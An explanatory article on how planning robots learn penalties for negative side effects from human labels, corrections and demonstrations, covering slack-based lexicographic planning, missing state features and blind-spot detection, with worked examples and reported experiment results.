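# Human labels on states and the teaching of new features for side-effect penalties

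## What a side-effect penalty is and what people can label

A robot can do its task well and still cause harm along the way, which AI safety researchers call a negative side effect. A common example is a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as it can. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe a robot whose model includes how long the pushing takes but nothing about dirt. The quickest route crosses a rug, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and soils it. The robot is working correctly, because this is the best plan when only time counts. A side-effect penalty is a function that assigns a penalty to each action in each situation for the side effects it causes. The robot uses this function alongside the reward for its task. The function is hard to obtain because it has to contain knowledge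 that the rug's owners have and the robot lacks.

### The model and what it leaves out

The planning software in such a robot often uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands, whether it is pushing the box, and what kind of floor lies under it. An action is something the robot can do next, such as moving to the neighbouring square. For every state and action, the model gives the probability of each state that may follow and a reward, which is a number for how good the step is for the task. "Markov" means that these numbers depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. In the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, every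 action takes one unit of time, so the optimal policy is the fastest one. The measurable aspects of a state are its features, and together they form the robot's state description. The robot cannot distinguish between two situations that agree on every feature.

Definitions of a side effect vary a little. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, counts any change in the real world that a plan causes and its goal did not prescribe, whether or not the change is welcome. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) uses a narrower definition: "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects". The common core of a negative side effect is an unwanted effect of an agent's actions that its model or objective does not include. The word "immediate" matters because the agent can attribute harm that appears right after an action to that action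 in that state. But if a rug survives thirty crossings and wears through on the next, no single crossing accounts for a fixed share of the damage. The learning method of Saisubramanian and colleagues cannot handle a penalty that does not divide into separate penalties for separate steps.

In its general form, the penalty depends on the agent's trajectory (the sequence of states and actions it goes through), the environment, and a parameter for the user's tolerance. The same push over the same rug can therefore receive a larger penalty in one household than in another. For immediate effects, the penalty reduces to $R_N(s,a)$, one number for each state $s$ and action $a$. The planner can then add this number to the task reward with fixed weights, as in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*. Alternatively, it can prioritize the task and reduce side effects only within a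 slack, the loss in task performance that the agent may accept.

Both approaches assume that the system's model is sufficient for its assigned task but omits details on which side effects depend. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) points out that a model may include only the features relevant to the task, so a model for moving a box may leave out dirt. Nobody can list every condition that an action needs in order to work as intended, or every indirect consequence it may have; planning researchers call these the qualification and ramification problems. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, adds that designers test a system in one setting while customers use it in many others, and that preferences differ between people and cultures. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught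 the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that was discovered only after the machines were in use in Asia.

Users specify little of what designers leave out. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, observe that a user often lacks the "time, patience, or foresight" to specify which things an agent may change, and may wrongly assume it has common sense about cats and vases. Klassen and colleagues expect the problem to grow when software learns the model from data. Someone who builds a model of a room by hand has to think about what is in the room, but someone who only writes a goal for a ready-made model may not even know which quantities the model contains.

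A side effect can occur even when the objective is sound. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The rule was sound, but the cars' software didn't account for the fact that edging forward would startle the birds.

Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect avoidable in a given environment if some policy completes the task with zero probability of causing it, and unavoidable otherwise. The agent can avoid dirtying the rug by taking a longer route if there is a strip of bare floor beside it, but not if the rug covers the whole floor. Whether a side effect is avoidable also depends on the available actions. The survey's example of an unavoidable effect is driving through puddles when every road to the destination has them, but in the 2022 paper's driving simulation the car can always cross a puddle slowly without splashing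 anyone, so the effect is always avoidable there. People can also change the surroundings, for instance by taking up the rug. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* develops this approach. An agent that has to cause some damage needs to know which damage is least, and not all kinds of human input convey this.

### What a person can supply

Suppose the room has a doormat as well as the rug, and that mud on the doormat is a small matter.

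The most informative answer a person can give is an exact penalty. In the box-pushing experiments, the simulated person assigns a penalty of 10 to a push over the more sensitive surface, 5 to a push over the less sensitive one, and none elsewhere. If the rug has a penalty of 10 and the doormat 5, the agent can work out that crossing three squares of doormat (15) is worse than crossing one square of rug (10). Saisubramanian and colleagues treat exact penalties as an ideal case, since it is often unrealistic to expect people to give them for randomly selected state-action pairs.

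A severity label gives only a category, usually none, mild or severe. If an owner labels the rug "severe" and the doormat "mild", the agent learns which is worse but not by how much. The researcher has to supply the ratio, and the experiments in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* assign the three categories penalties of 0, 5 and 10. With those penalties, the agent would prefer soiling one square of rug to soiling three of doormat, even if the owner labeled everything correctly and thinks a soiled rug is fifty times worse than a muddy mat.

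With a binary label, a person judges an action acceptable or unacceptable, so what the agent learns depends heavily on where that person draws the line. Saisubramanian and colleagues simulate a strict judge, who disapproves of every side effect, and a lenient one, who disapproves only of severe ones. Their agent gives every disapproved action the same penalty, equal to the largest in the problem. The doormat therefore gets the same penalty as the rug under the strict judge and, like bare floor, no penalty under the lenient one.

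The agent also converts several other kinds of input into binary labels, and the conversion adds errors. When a person stops the robot at the edge of the rug and sends it left, the agent marks the move left as acceptable and every other action in that state as unacceptable, including a step back that may be harmless. When a person demonstrates a route, the agent marks its own planned action as unacceptable wherever it differs from the demonstration. When a person picks the safer of two actions, the procedure in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* marks the other as unacceptable even if both were safe.

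Permission applies to a feature of the world, while the labels described so far apply to particular states and actions. For example, the agent asks whether it may change the carpet from clean to dirty. Zhang and colleagues sort features into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it has no information about, which it leaves alone until the user gives permission. In their example, the agent has to turn off a switch. The quickest path crosses a carpet, and slower ones involve opening a door or moving boxes that may hold something fragile. Giving permission takes the user little effort, because a single answer about the carpet covers every path that would dirty it. But the user can only allow or forbid a change, and can't say that a dirty carpet is tolerable but worse than an open door. Zhang and colleagues mention finer rules, such as allowing a box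 to move only a short distance, but set them aside for simplicity.

These answers are of little use if the agent's state description cannot record them. Teaching the agent a new feature makes that possible. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person moves a robot arm by hand from above a laptop outwards, a movement called a feature trace. From several traces, the robot learns a measure of closeness to the laptop. For the rug, a person might lead the robot from the middle of the pile to the bare floor. The learned feature is a scale from 1 down to 0, which doesn't include a judgement that high values are bad. In their system, that judgement comes from the correction that prompted the lesson.

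### A missing judgement and a missing feature

An agent may soil the rug because it can represent the relevant feature but does not know that the effect is bad. Human labels can supply that knowledge. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that anyone minds scratches. Similarly, the agent in Zhang and colleagues' carpet example predicts that the carpet will get dirty but does not know whether this is allowed. Labels may be enough even when the agent cannot represent the damage, provided it can observe the conditions that cause it. The standard box-pushing agent has no feature for dirt, but its state description includes the surface type, so it can attach a penalty to pushes on one type of surface and plan around them.

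Labels cannot teach the agent the right penalty when the state description lacks a feature that the penalty depends on. Saisubramanian and colleagues deliberately create this situation by removing the surface type, so the agent has to predict the penalty only from whether it is pushing the box. A push on the rug and a push on bare floor are then the same input, and truthful labels for the two contradict each other. Suppose a quarter of the labelled pushes crossed the rug, at a penalty of 10 each, and the rest carried no penalty. A model that minimises squared error will predict 2.5 for every push. A detour around the rug takes more pushes than the straight line over it, so the detour gets a higher total penalty. More labels of the same sort only reinforce that estimate of 2.5. The robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop has the same defect if it has no feature for its distance from the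 laptop. A missing feature is one that matters to the person but is absent from the robot's state description.

Klassen and colleagues make a similar distinction about the person who writes the goal. That person may leave out the vase because they never thought the robot could break it, even though the model can represent vases. Or the model may have no vocabulary for the effect, so even someone who foresees it cannot directly write it into the goal. They suggest that large general-purpose models learned from data may have vocabularies rich enough to express many more side effects. This would turn some missing features into missing judgements, which are easier to supply. It would not help a person who has never thought of the effect, because missing features and missing judgements are gaps in the agent, not in the person's foresight.

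### How an agent interprets human input

People make mistakes when they correct or demonstrate, so the agent needs a model of how their input relates to what they want. The usual one is the noisy-choice model, or Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks better options with exponentially higher probability. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of choosing option $c$ from a set $C$, in its simpler form, as
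$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(c')}},$$
where $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for and $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person chooses well. If the route around the rug is worth 2 more than the route across it, a person with $\beta=1$ takes it about 88 percent of the time. At $\beta=0$ both routes are equally likely, and at $\beta=3$ the person takes the better one more than 99 percent of the time. The agent applies the formula in reverse, using Bayes' rule to find which rewards would make the observed choices likely. The result depends heavily on the assumed $\beta$. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises, so it is safer to guess too low than too high. The model also gives too much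 weight to groups of similar options. In an example from *LESS is More* (2020), one path leads left and three equally good ones lead right, and the formula gives "left" a probability of a quarter where a half would be more sensible. Random noise also doesn't cover all the ways in which people fall short of the best choice, an objection that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats as the more serious one.

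Learning from demonstrations applies the same model to a whole performance of the task. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the underlying problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which is to recover a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it. The reward is commonly a weighted sum of features, and the agent has to estimate the weights. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among all the paths the person could have taken. They illustrate this on a grid with a rug, where the weights concern going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. When a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the agent learns that going on the rug is bad but nothing about the goal. A single demonstration also rules out rewards under which the goal is bad or the dirt is good. This extra information depends on the person weighing everything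 that matters, which people often fail to do. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee, concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the distance was unimportant or the teacher was busy with the cup. In their version of the model, each feature has its own $\beta_i$, which multiplies the feature's weight, so when $\beta_i$ is close to zero the demonstrations fit any weight equally well. Such a feature is underspecified, meaning that the robot can represent it but the person's input carries too little information about it.

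## Severity labels for a planner that does not know its side effects

A planner that starts with no knowledge of its side effects can learn a penalty function from people after it is deployed. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) proposed a three-step method, which their 2022 paper describes more fully. The agent collects labels for some of its actions, trains a statistical model to predict the penalty for the others, and then plans again, giving the task priority over avoiding side effects. Because the planner uses only the predicted penalties, the coarseness of a label matters only if it changes which plan ranks best.

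The method does not change the agent's original model. Engineers test a self-driving car's model at length for things like yielding to pedestrians. If they rewrote its reward function to account for splashed water, they could disrupt that behaviour, and they would have to take the cars off the road and test everything again. A separate penalty function avoids this, and nobody has to express the minutes lost on a detour and the cost of cleaning a rug in the same unit.

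### From labels to penalties

In the main experiments, the agent picks a state and an action at random, never the same pair twice, and asks a simulated person about the pair. The person either states the exact penalty or says whether they approve of the action. The largest query budget is 7,000 questions.

For pairs it has not asked about, the agent relies on a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by simple tests on the features, such as whether the agent is pushing the box. To choose the forest's settings, the program tries many at random. It trains a forest with each on two thirds of the labels and checks it against the remaining third, repeating this until each third has been used for checking. It then keeps the settings with the smallest squared error. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that any other regression method would work.

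The choice of features probably matters more than the choice of method. In box-pushing, the forest's state features are whether the agent is pushing the box and what surface it is on. Location is not included, so a label from one corner of the room applies to the same surface everywhere. An agent given only its location could learn to avoid pushing on particular squares, but it would need labels for each one. In driving, the features are the car's speed, whether there is a puddle, and whether a pedestrian is near.

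This makes the learning problem very small. Box-pushing, with three kinds of surface, has six combinations of state features, and driving has eight. Only two combinations in each domain carry a penalty. The experiments therefore give little evidence of how many labels a household robot with hundreds of features would need.

### Planning within a slack

Once the agent has predicted the penalties, it looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty among those that stay within the slack. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) gives the example of a task whose lowest possible cost is 10. With a slack of 5, the agent may choose any plan that costs between 10 and 15.

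The user can set the slack, or an algorithm can compute the least slack that avoids all side effects. The algorithm first solves the task while ignoring side effects and records the expected cost from the starting state. It then disables every action that causes a side effect, solves the task again, and returns the difference between the two costs. If the lowest expected cost is 10 with all actions allowed and 15 without the harmful ones, the least slack is 5. If no plan reaches the goal without the harmful actions, the side effects are unavoidable and the algorithm returns infinity.

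Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that this is the minimum when the effects are avoidable, provided the algorithm has the true list of harmful actions and solves both problems exactly. An agent in someone's house has only labels. If they are lenient, the algorithm would disable only the severely harmful actions, and the slack it returned could be too small for a plan that avoids the side effects. Even a correct slack can be more than the user will accept. If the robot needs ten times as long to go around the rug, the user may prefer some dirt and can set a smaller slack by hand.

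Some evidence suggests that people accept the idea of slack. Saisubramanian's talk describes a survey with 183 valid responses about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the walls and 183 about a self-driving car that brakes harshly and drives fast through potholes. Respondents were generally willing to accept a bounded loss, such as a longer route, and more so for the car. However, they were answering a questionnaire and did not experience the delay themselves.

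Within the slack, the planner uses task cost only to break ties between plans with the same penalty. Suppose a slack of a quarter of the task's cost leaves an expected penalty of 3, and a slack of half the cost removes it. A planner with the larger slack will use all of it to remove those three units, and would do the same to remove a hundredth of a unit. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that this is often a poor trade-off.

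To enforce the limit, the planner removes actions one state at a time, using a rule from *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015). "Lexicographic" means that the planner settles the more important objective first. For a slack $\delta$, an action stays available in state $s$ if it loses no more than $\eta$ in expected task reward compared with the best action:
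$$A_2(s)=\Big\{a\in A:\ \max_{a'}Q_1(s,a')-Q_1(s,a)\le\eta\Big\},\qquad \eta=(1-\gamma)\,\delta .$$
Here $Q_1(s,a)$ is the expected total task reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then does the task as well as it can. The planner multiplies a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay. From the remaining actions, the planner chooses those that lead to the lowest total penalty.

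The factor $(1-\gamma)$ comes from the worst case, in which the agent loses $\eta$ at every step. Its total loss is then $\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^2\eta+\dots=\eta/(1-\gamma)$, which equals $\delta$. The rule therefore guarantees that the agent never exceeds its slack, but it allows only a small loss on each action. With $\gamma=0.95$, the value Saisubramanian and colleagues use in their experiments, a slack of 5 allows a loss of 0.25 per action.

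The per-action rule prevents an agent from using all its slack at once. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, show this on a strip of four squares with a rug. The agent has a slack of 5 and can wrap the box in a protective sheet at a cost of 5. Wrapping the box would prevent the damage without exceeding the slack, but a planner using the rule never does it, even when it knows every side effect perfectly. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, add that plans made under the rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. They instead apply the slack to the total expected cost from the starting state, which is presumably what a user who allows "five extra minutes" means.

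### An example with three routes

In this invented example, a robot can push a box to its goal in 10, 12 or 15 steps. The 10-step route causes two severe side effects, the 12-step route causes two mild ones, and the 15-step route causes none. The true penalty is 10 for each severe effect and 5 for each mild one. The robot has to commit to one route, and the slack applies to that whole route.

| | Exact penalties | Strict binary labels | Lenient binary labels |
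|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, two severe effects | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 steps, two mild effects | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 steps, no effects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice with slack 2 | 12 steps | 10 steps | 12 steps |
| Choice with slack 5 | 15 steps | 15 steps | 12 steps |

With a slack of 2, the clean route is too long. With exact penalties, the robot takes the route with mild effects. Strict labels, given by a person who objects to every kind of damage, put the full penalty of 10 on every effect, so the two remaining routes tie at 20. The planner breaks the tie in favour of the task and takes the 10-step route, which does the worst damage of any route.

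With a slack of 5, strict labels work as well as exact ones because the robot only has to know which route has no side effects. Lenient labels now fail because their judge approved the mild side effects. The 12-step and 15-step routes therefore both have a predicted penalty of zero, so the robot takes the shorter one and causes two mild side effects that the user had allowed enough time to avoid.

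A severity label of none, mild or severe would lead to the right choice in both cases. The researcher could set the mild penalty anywhere between zero and the severe penalty, because the two harmful routes have the same number of effects. The exact ratio between the penalties matters only when the numbers of effects differ, as in the earlier choice between one square of rug and three of doormat. Saisubramanian and colleagues say their framework supports graded approval of this kind, although their experiments use only approval and disapproval.

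If the slack limits only the average length, the best policy may be random, as Miura and colleagues show. With strict labels and a slack of 2, the robot could take the 15-step route on 40 percent of its runs and the 10-step route on the rest. The average is then 12 steps, and the predicted penalty falls from 20 to 12. But the robot would still cause severe damage on 60 percent of its runs, which it could avoid entirely by always taking the 12-step route.

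### The box-pushing and driving experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the labels in two simulations, each with five layouts on a 15×15 grid, and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution. The box-pushing penalties were 10, 5 or 0 depending on the surface, as described earlier. In the driving simulation, the car can move in four directions, at a cost of 1 per square when driving fast and 2 when driving slowly. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which carries a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is near and 5 otherwise. For comparison, the researchers included an agent with perfect knowledge of the side effects and one that never learns about them.

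When the side effects were avoidable, exact penalties and strict labels both greatly reduced the average penalty within about 500 queries. Lenient labels did worse because they provide no information about mild effects, however many labels are collected.

Strict labels did nearly as well as exact ones partly because of the set-up. The least-slack algorithm set the slack in these runs, so there was enough for a clean plan. An agent with that much slack doesn't need to know how bad an effect is, as in the three-route example with a slack of 5. The result shows that degrees of harm are unnecessary when the user can allow enough slack to avoid all harm, but it doesn't show that strict labels are as good as exact ones in general.

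Five hundred queries are a lot to ask of one person. At ten seconds per answer, they would take about 83 minutes, and the full budget of 7,000 would take more than 19 hours. Saisubramanian and colleagues also note that a person may find it hard to judge a single action without seeing what the agent is doing overall.

Corrections needed fewer samples than any of these labels. They are concentrated on the agent's own route, and each one gives the agent information about every action in that state. However, someone has to watch the robot all the time. Demonstrations are easier to give and were better than no feedback, but they did not always reduce the penalty, even when there were more of them. They contain few examples of bad actions and nothing about states that the demonstrator never visits. The agent also cannot use a demonstrated detour that exceeds the slack.

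The researchers also let agents explore in a simulator, taking a random action 10, 50 or 90 percent of the time. The three versions performed similarly, and all stayed near the route the agent would have taken anyway. This was often enough, because the agent does its task in those states. It suggests that many of the 500 random questions concern places where the robot would never go. Exploration still requires human judgement, because somebody has to write the penalties into the simulator.

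Saisubramanian and colleagues also compared their use of slack with an agent that subtracts 0.8 times its measure of side effects from the task reward, instead of putting the task first. This agent did poorly at every budget when it had to learn the side effects from exact penalties, but with a perfect model it sometimes matched the agent that knew everything. They had adapted it from a method whose assumptions do not hold in their setting, so its poor results are weak evidence against fixed weights in general.

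*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* also tests slack as low as 40 percent of the minimum needed for a plan without side effects. The penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, with little harm to task performance. More slack did not help agents trained on some kinds of feedback, because they had not learned where the damage occurred.

These results are hard to reconcile with the per-action rule as published. With a discount factor of 0.95, even an endless fast drive has a total cost of 20. The least slack was typically within 15 percent of the task's cost, so it was about 3 at most, which the rule turns into an allowance of 0.15 per action. Slowing down for one puddle adds one unit of cost, so the rule, taken literally, would never let the car slow down. The planner may have used a looser limit, which Wray and colleagues say is possible in practice, or the car may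 have found routes of equal length around the puddles.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the older planner again on 15×15 grids, with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the allowance per action smaller still. Even with a perfect model of the side effects, it caused damage in about 97 percent of simulated box-pushing runs and in all driving runs, the same as an agent with no knowledge of them. Their own planner can use its slack at any step. In box-pushing, it found no plan with a slack of 15 percent but avoided all damage with 20 or 25 percent. In driving, it caused damage in 0.05 percent of runs. The earlier papers tested the different kinds of label with the same planner, so their ranking probably stands, but it is much less certain how much damage a real agent would avoid with them.

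### When every route does some damage

When side effects are unavoidable, the least-slack algorithm returns infinity, and someone has to choose the slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15 percent of the expected task cost, because the least slack in problems with avoidable side effects was typically within that range. They made damage unavoidable in box-pushing by ensuring that every path to the goal crossed some surface where it would occur.

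Strict labels did worse in these problems. When every route includes disapproved pushes, an agent that gives them all the same penalty can only compare routes by how many they include. It will choose two severe pushes over three mild ones because it predicts penalties of 20 and 30, although the true penalties are 20 and 15. Lenient labels keep the distinction between severe and mild, and they performed about as well as before. Demonstrations now did as well as the other methods, possibly because a demonstrator who cannot avoid all damage has to show the least harmful route.

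The evidence for this comes mainly from box-pushing. The 2020 paper mentions similar results for driving, but the 2022 paper reports none because it counts every splash as avoidable.

That explanation leaves out the slack. If slowing down at every puddle would exceed the slack the user allows, the car must splash somebody, and it can't use a strict judge's labels to decide whom to spare. Strict labels should therefore work poorly whenever the slack is too small for a clean plan, as in the three-route example with a slack of 2. A person who labels actions one at a time usually can't know whether a clean plan will fit within the slack, so they can't tell whether strict or lenient labels will serve them better. If they can grade the effects as mild or severe, they don't have to guess.

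### Wrong labels

All the labels in these experiments come from a program that knows the true penalties and labels without error. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that real people would get some exact penalties wrong. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise reports that people who score an agent's behaviour with numbers usually give scores that are not optimal for teaching it. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) uses categories of safety instead of numerical costs, on the grounds that designers find costs harder to specify.

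Severity categories don't prevent labeling mistakes, and more queries don't necessarily correct them. Suppose that the strict judge in the three-route example answers a random 10 percent of queries wrongly, and that every step is a push. With enough labels, the random forest will predict a penalty of about 1 for a push on harmless floor and 9 for a push on either harmful surface. The predicted penalty is then 15 for the clean route and 26 for the 10-step route, so a robot with a slack of 5 still takes the clean route. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, the predictions per push are 2.5 and 7.5. The totals become 37.5 for the clean route and 35 for the 10-step route, so the robot takes the 10-step route, which has two severe effects. More answers from the same judge would only bring the forest's predictions closer to those averages.

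*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) reports a similar pattern for agents that learn by trial and error with advice from a trainer. Giving advice more often had little effect compared with making it more consistent. When the advice was often bad, additional advice slightly reduced the agent's reward. Although these agents are a different kind of learner, the finding suggests that 500 careful labels may be more useful than 7,000 hasty ones. The experiments with perfect labels cannot test that.

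### Delayed harm and catastrophic harm

Srivastava and colleagues extend severity labels to harm that builds up, which penalties on single actions cannot capture. Their agent receives one label (none, mild or severe) for an entire run. In box-pushing, a run is mild if the robot dirties up to a quarter of the rug and severe if it dirties more. From these labels, the agent learns a finite state controller, a small machine that reads the run step by step and moves between internal states. With eight internal states and 75 labelled runs, the controller correctly classified about 91 percent of 305 new box-pushing runs. In driving, a controller with seven internal states learned from 300 runs and was right about 89 percent of the time. A designer still has to supply the high-level facts that the controller reads, such as "puddle with pedestrians" or "high speed". The training data contained no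 deliberate errors.

This version also needs no numbers for mild and severe harm. The user limits how often each may occur, and the planner looks for the best way to do the task within those limits and the slack. If these constraints are too tight, it finds no plan, as happened in box-pushing with a slack of 15 percent. The earlier method always produces a plan when the task itself has a solution, but that plan may cause damage that the agent cannot avoid within the slack.

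Putting the task first is the wrong order for catastrophic harm, because the slack does not depend on the size of the penalty. If the only safe route is one step longer than the slack allows, the robot will not take it, whether the penalty for the alternative is 10 or 10 million. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude such cases and say that the order may have to change when safety is at stake.

Wray and colleagues' model allows the order of priorities to depend on the state. In their example, a tired driver gives strict priority to roads where the car can drive itself, while a rested driver puts travel time first, with some slack. A robot could similarly put side effects first near people and its task first elsewhere. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) examines strict priorities of this kind and identifies a condition under which no single reward number can represent them. If no amount of saved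 time can make up for an injury, no finite penalty for the injury expresses that in every problem. But strict priority for safety also makes wrong labels more harmful. A robot that may not trade side effects against its task would take any detour, however long, to avoid a harmless patch of floor that someone mislabelled "severe".

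## Labels that depend on something the agent cannot represent

A truthful label can mislead an agent that cannot perceive what the label depends on. This happened to the box-pushing robot once its state description no longer included the surface type. In the same experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues reduced the car's state description to its speed, so the car could not distinguish driving fast through a puddle from driving fast on a dry road.

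The researchers removed the surface type, the puddles and the pedestrians because the tasks did not need them, and a designer might leave them out for the same reason. In both simulations, the agent became worse at learning about side effects and reducing them.

For the box-pushing robot, the averaged penalty makes a clean detour look worse than the rug, as calculated earlier. The car instead fails to slow down in the right places. Suppose its route has 20 squares, three of them with puddles, and the user allows three extra units of time, enough to slow down at every puddle. The car learns from the labels that fast driving does harm on about 15 percent of squares and slow driving on none. Since all fast squares have the same predicted penalty, slowing down on any three of them looks equally good. If the car picks three at random, it will still splash through 2.55 of the three puddles on average.

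More labels would only make the average more precise. The standard error of the 15 percent estimate is about 3.6 percentage points with 100 labels for fast driving and about 0.4 with 7,000, but even with 7,000 the car could not predict where fast driving does harm.

Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the expected penalty when one state stands for several real situations. This is sensible for an agent that has to act without knowing which situation it is in, but it hides disagreement between the labels. A predicted penalty of 2.5 may mean that every push does slight damage, or that a quarter of pushes do severe damage and the rest do none. The second case is the only one where the agent has something to find out, namely which pushes do the damage.

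An agent can sometimes use location in place of a missing feature, but what it learns about one location does not generalise well to others. In a further experiment by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the car's state description contained its position on a grid but no information about potholes. The car could have learned the position of each pothole separately, but a label for one gave it no information about the others. Learning from labels failed to reduce the damage, which the researchers attribute to the limited state description. They also simulated a helper who could fill potholes or lower the speed limit. After observing ten runs, and when able to try every possible change, the helper prevented all the damage, even though the car still had no information about potholes.

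### Treating disagreement as a warning

Conflicting labels can show an agent where its state description is inadequate. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned to drive in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, it cannot tell an ambulance from any other large vehicle, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help, because the two situations look the same to the car but require different actions.

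They call such a situation a blind spot. Let $o$ be what the agent perceives and $\pi(o)$ the action it has learned to take. Then $o$ is a blind spot if
$$\exists\, s \text{ that looks like } o \text{ such that } \pi(o) \text{ is unacceptable in } s .$$
Because one such state is enough, a single reliable "unacceptable" label proves that $o$ is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels proves that it is not one. If one in a hundred large vehicles is an ambulance, the chance that 100 labelled encounters include none is about 37 percent, and for 300 encounters it is about 5 percent.

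The agent uses the result to decide when to ask for help, without changing its learned policy. If the car changed its policy for all large vehicles, it would either stop for every van or drive past every ambulance. With a warning attached to situations involving large vehicles, it can ask a person what to do.

Labels disagree for two reasons, which *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes in more detail. First, the agent is missing a feature, so states that look the same to it can correctly receive different labels. Second, converting demonstrations into labels, as described earlier, can give even a safe state some "unacceptable" labels.

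A majority vote handles this badly because dangerous situations are rare. In an article by MIT CSAIL, *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, Ramakrishnan warns that the system would "eventually learn to predict all situations as safe". The researchers instead use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a method for combining unreliable labels that is common in crowdsourcing. Suppose a state has $n$ labels, of which $k$ are "unacceptable". If $\alpha$ is the share of states that are blind spots, $u$ the rate of "unacceptable" labels in blind spots, and $v$ the rate in safe states, the probability that this state is a blind spot is
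$$\frac{\alpha\,u^{k}(1-u)^{n-k}}{\alpha\,u^{k}(1-u)^{n-k}+(1-\alpha)\,v^{k}(1-v)^{n-k}} .$$

The algorithm estimates all three rates, $\alpha$, $u$ and $v$, from the labels. It first takes the proportion of "unacceptable" labels in each state as a rough probability that the state is a blind spot. It then uses these probabilities to estimate the rates, updates the probabilities with the formula, and repeats both steps until the values converge. When a person judges the agent's own actions directly, safe states never receive "unacceptable" labels, so the researchers fix $v$ at zero.

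For example, let $\alpha$ be 10 percent and $u$ 20 percent. With direct judgements, one "unacceptable" label among ten means the state is certainly a blind spot, while ten "acceptable" labels reduce the probability that it is one from 10 to 1.2 percent. With labels from demonstrations and a $v$ of 2 percent, that probability is only 15 percent after one "unacceptable" label among ten, and 69 percent after two.

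The formula uses the same $u$ for every blind spot, so it can underestimate the probability of rare dangers. If the danger in one state appears only once in a hundred encounters, ten "acceptable" labels should reduce the probability that the danger exists from 10 percent to about 9 percent, not to 1.2 percent.

These estimates cover only states for which the agent has labels. To predict which other states are blind spots, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest on the features the agent has. Since blind spots are rare, they repeat examples of them in the training data. They set the threshold for a warning so that the share of flagged states matches the estimated share of blind spots. The method works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. The car has no feature for "ambulance", but it may perceive size and colour, and ambulances tend to be large and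 white.

### How well the warnings worked

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games. In Catcher, a paddle catches falling fruit. The agent practised with good fruit only, but in the "real" version some fruit is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly underneath it. In Flappy Bird, a bird flies between pipes, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near copper pipes. The agent could not perceive the type of fruit or the material of the pipes.

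A program stood in for the person. Its strict version accepted only the best action, and its lenient version objected only to the more serious mistakes. In Catcher, the researchers used the F1 score to measure how well the agent predicted blind spots in new states. The score is 1 when the agent finds every blind spot and raises no false alarms. With the strict version, direct labels on random states gave a score of 0.99. With the lenient version, the score was 0.70 for direct labels on random states, 0.52 for corrections and 0.27 for demonstrations. People don't normally label random states, as the researchers acknowledge, so the scores for corrections and demonstrations are more relevant to practice.

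They then let the agent act in the "real" game and ask for the best action whenever it predicted a blind spot. These are the results for Flappy Bird, with the share of steps at which the agent asked for help in brackets:

| How the agent learned its blind spots | Reward, strict judge | Reward, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks for help | −319 (0%) | −316 (0%) |
| Demonstrations | −198 (20%) | −186 (23%) |
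| Demonstrations, with a review of differing actions | −151 (25%) | −373 (5%) |
| Corrections | −147 (21%) | −125 (14%) |
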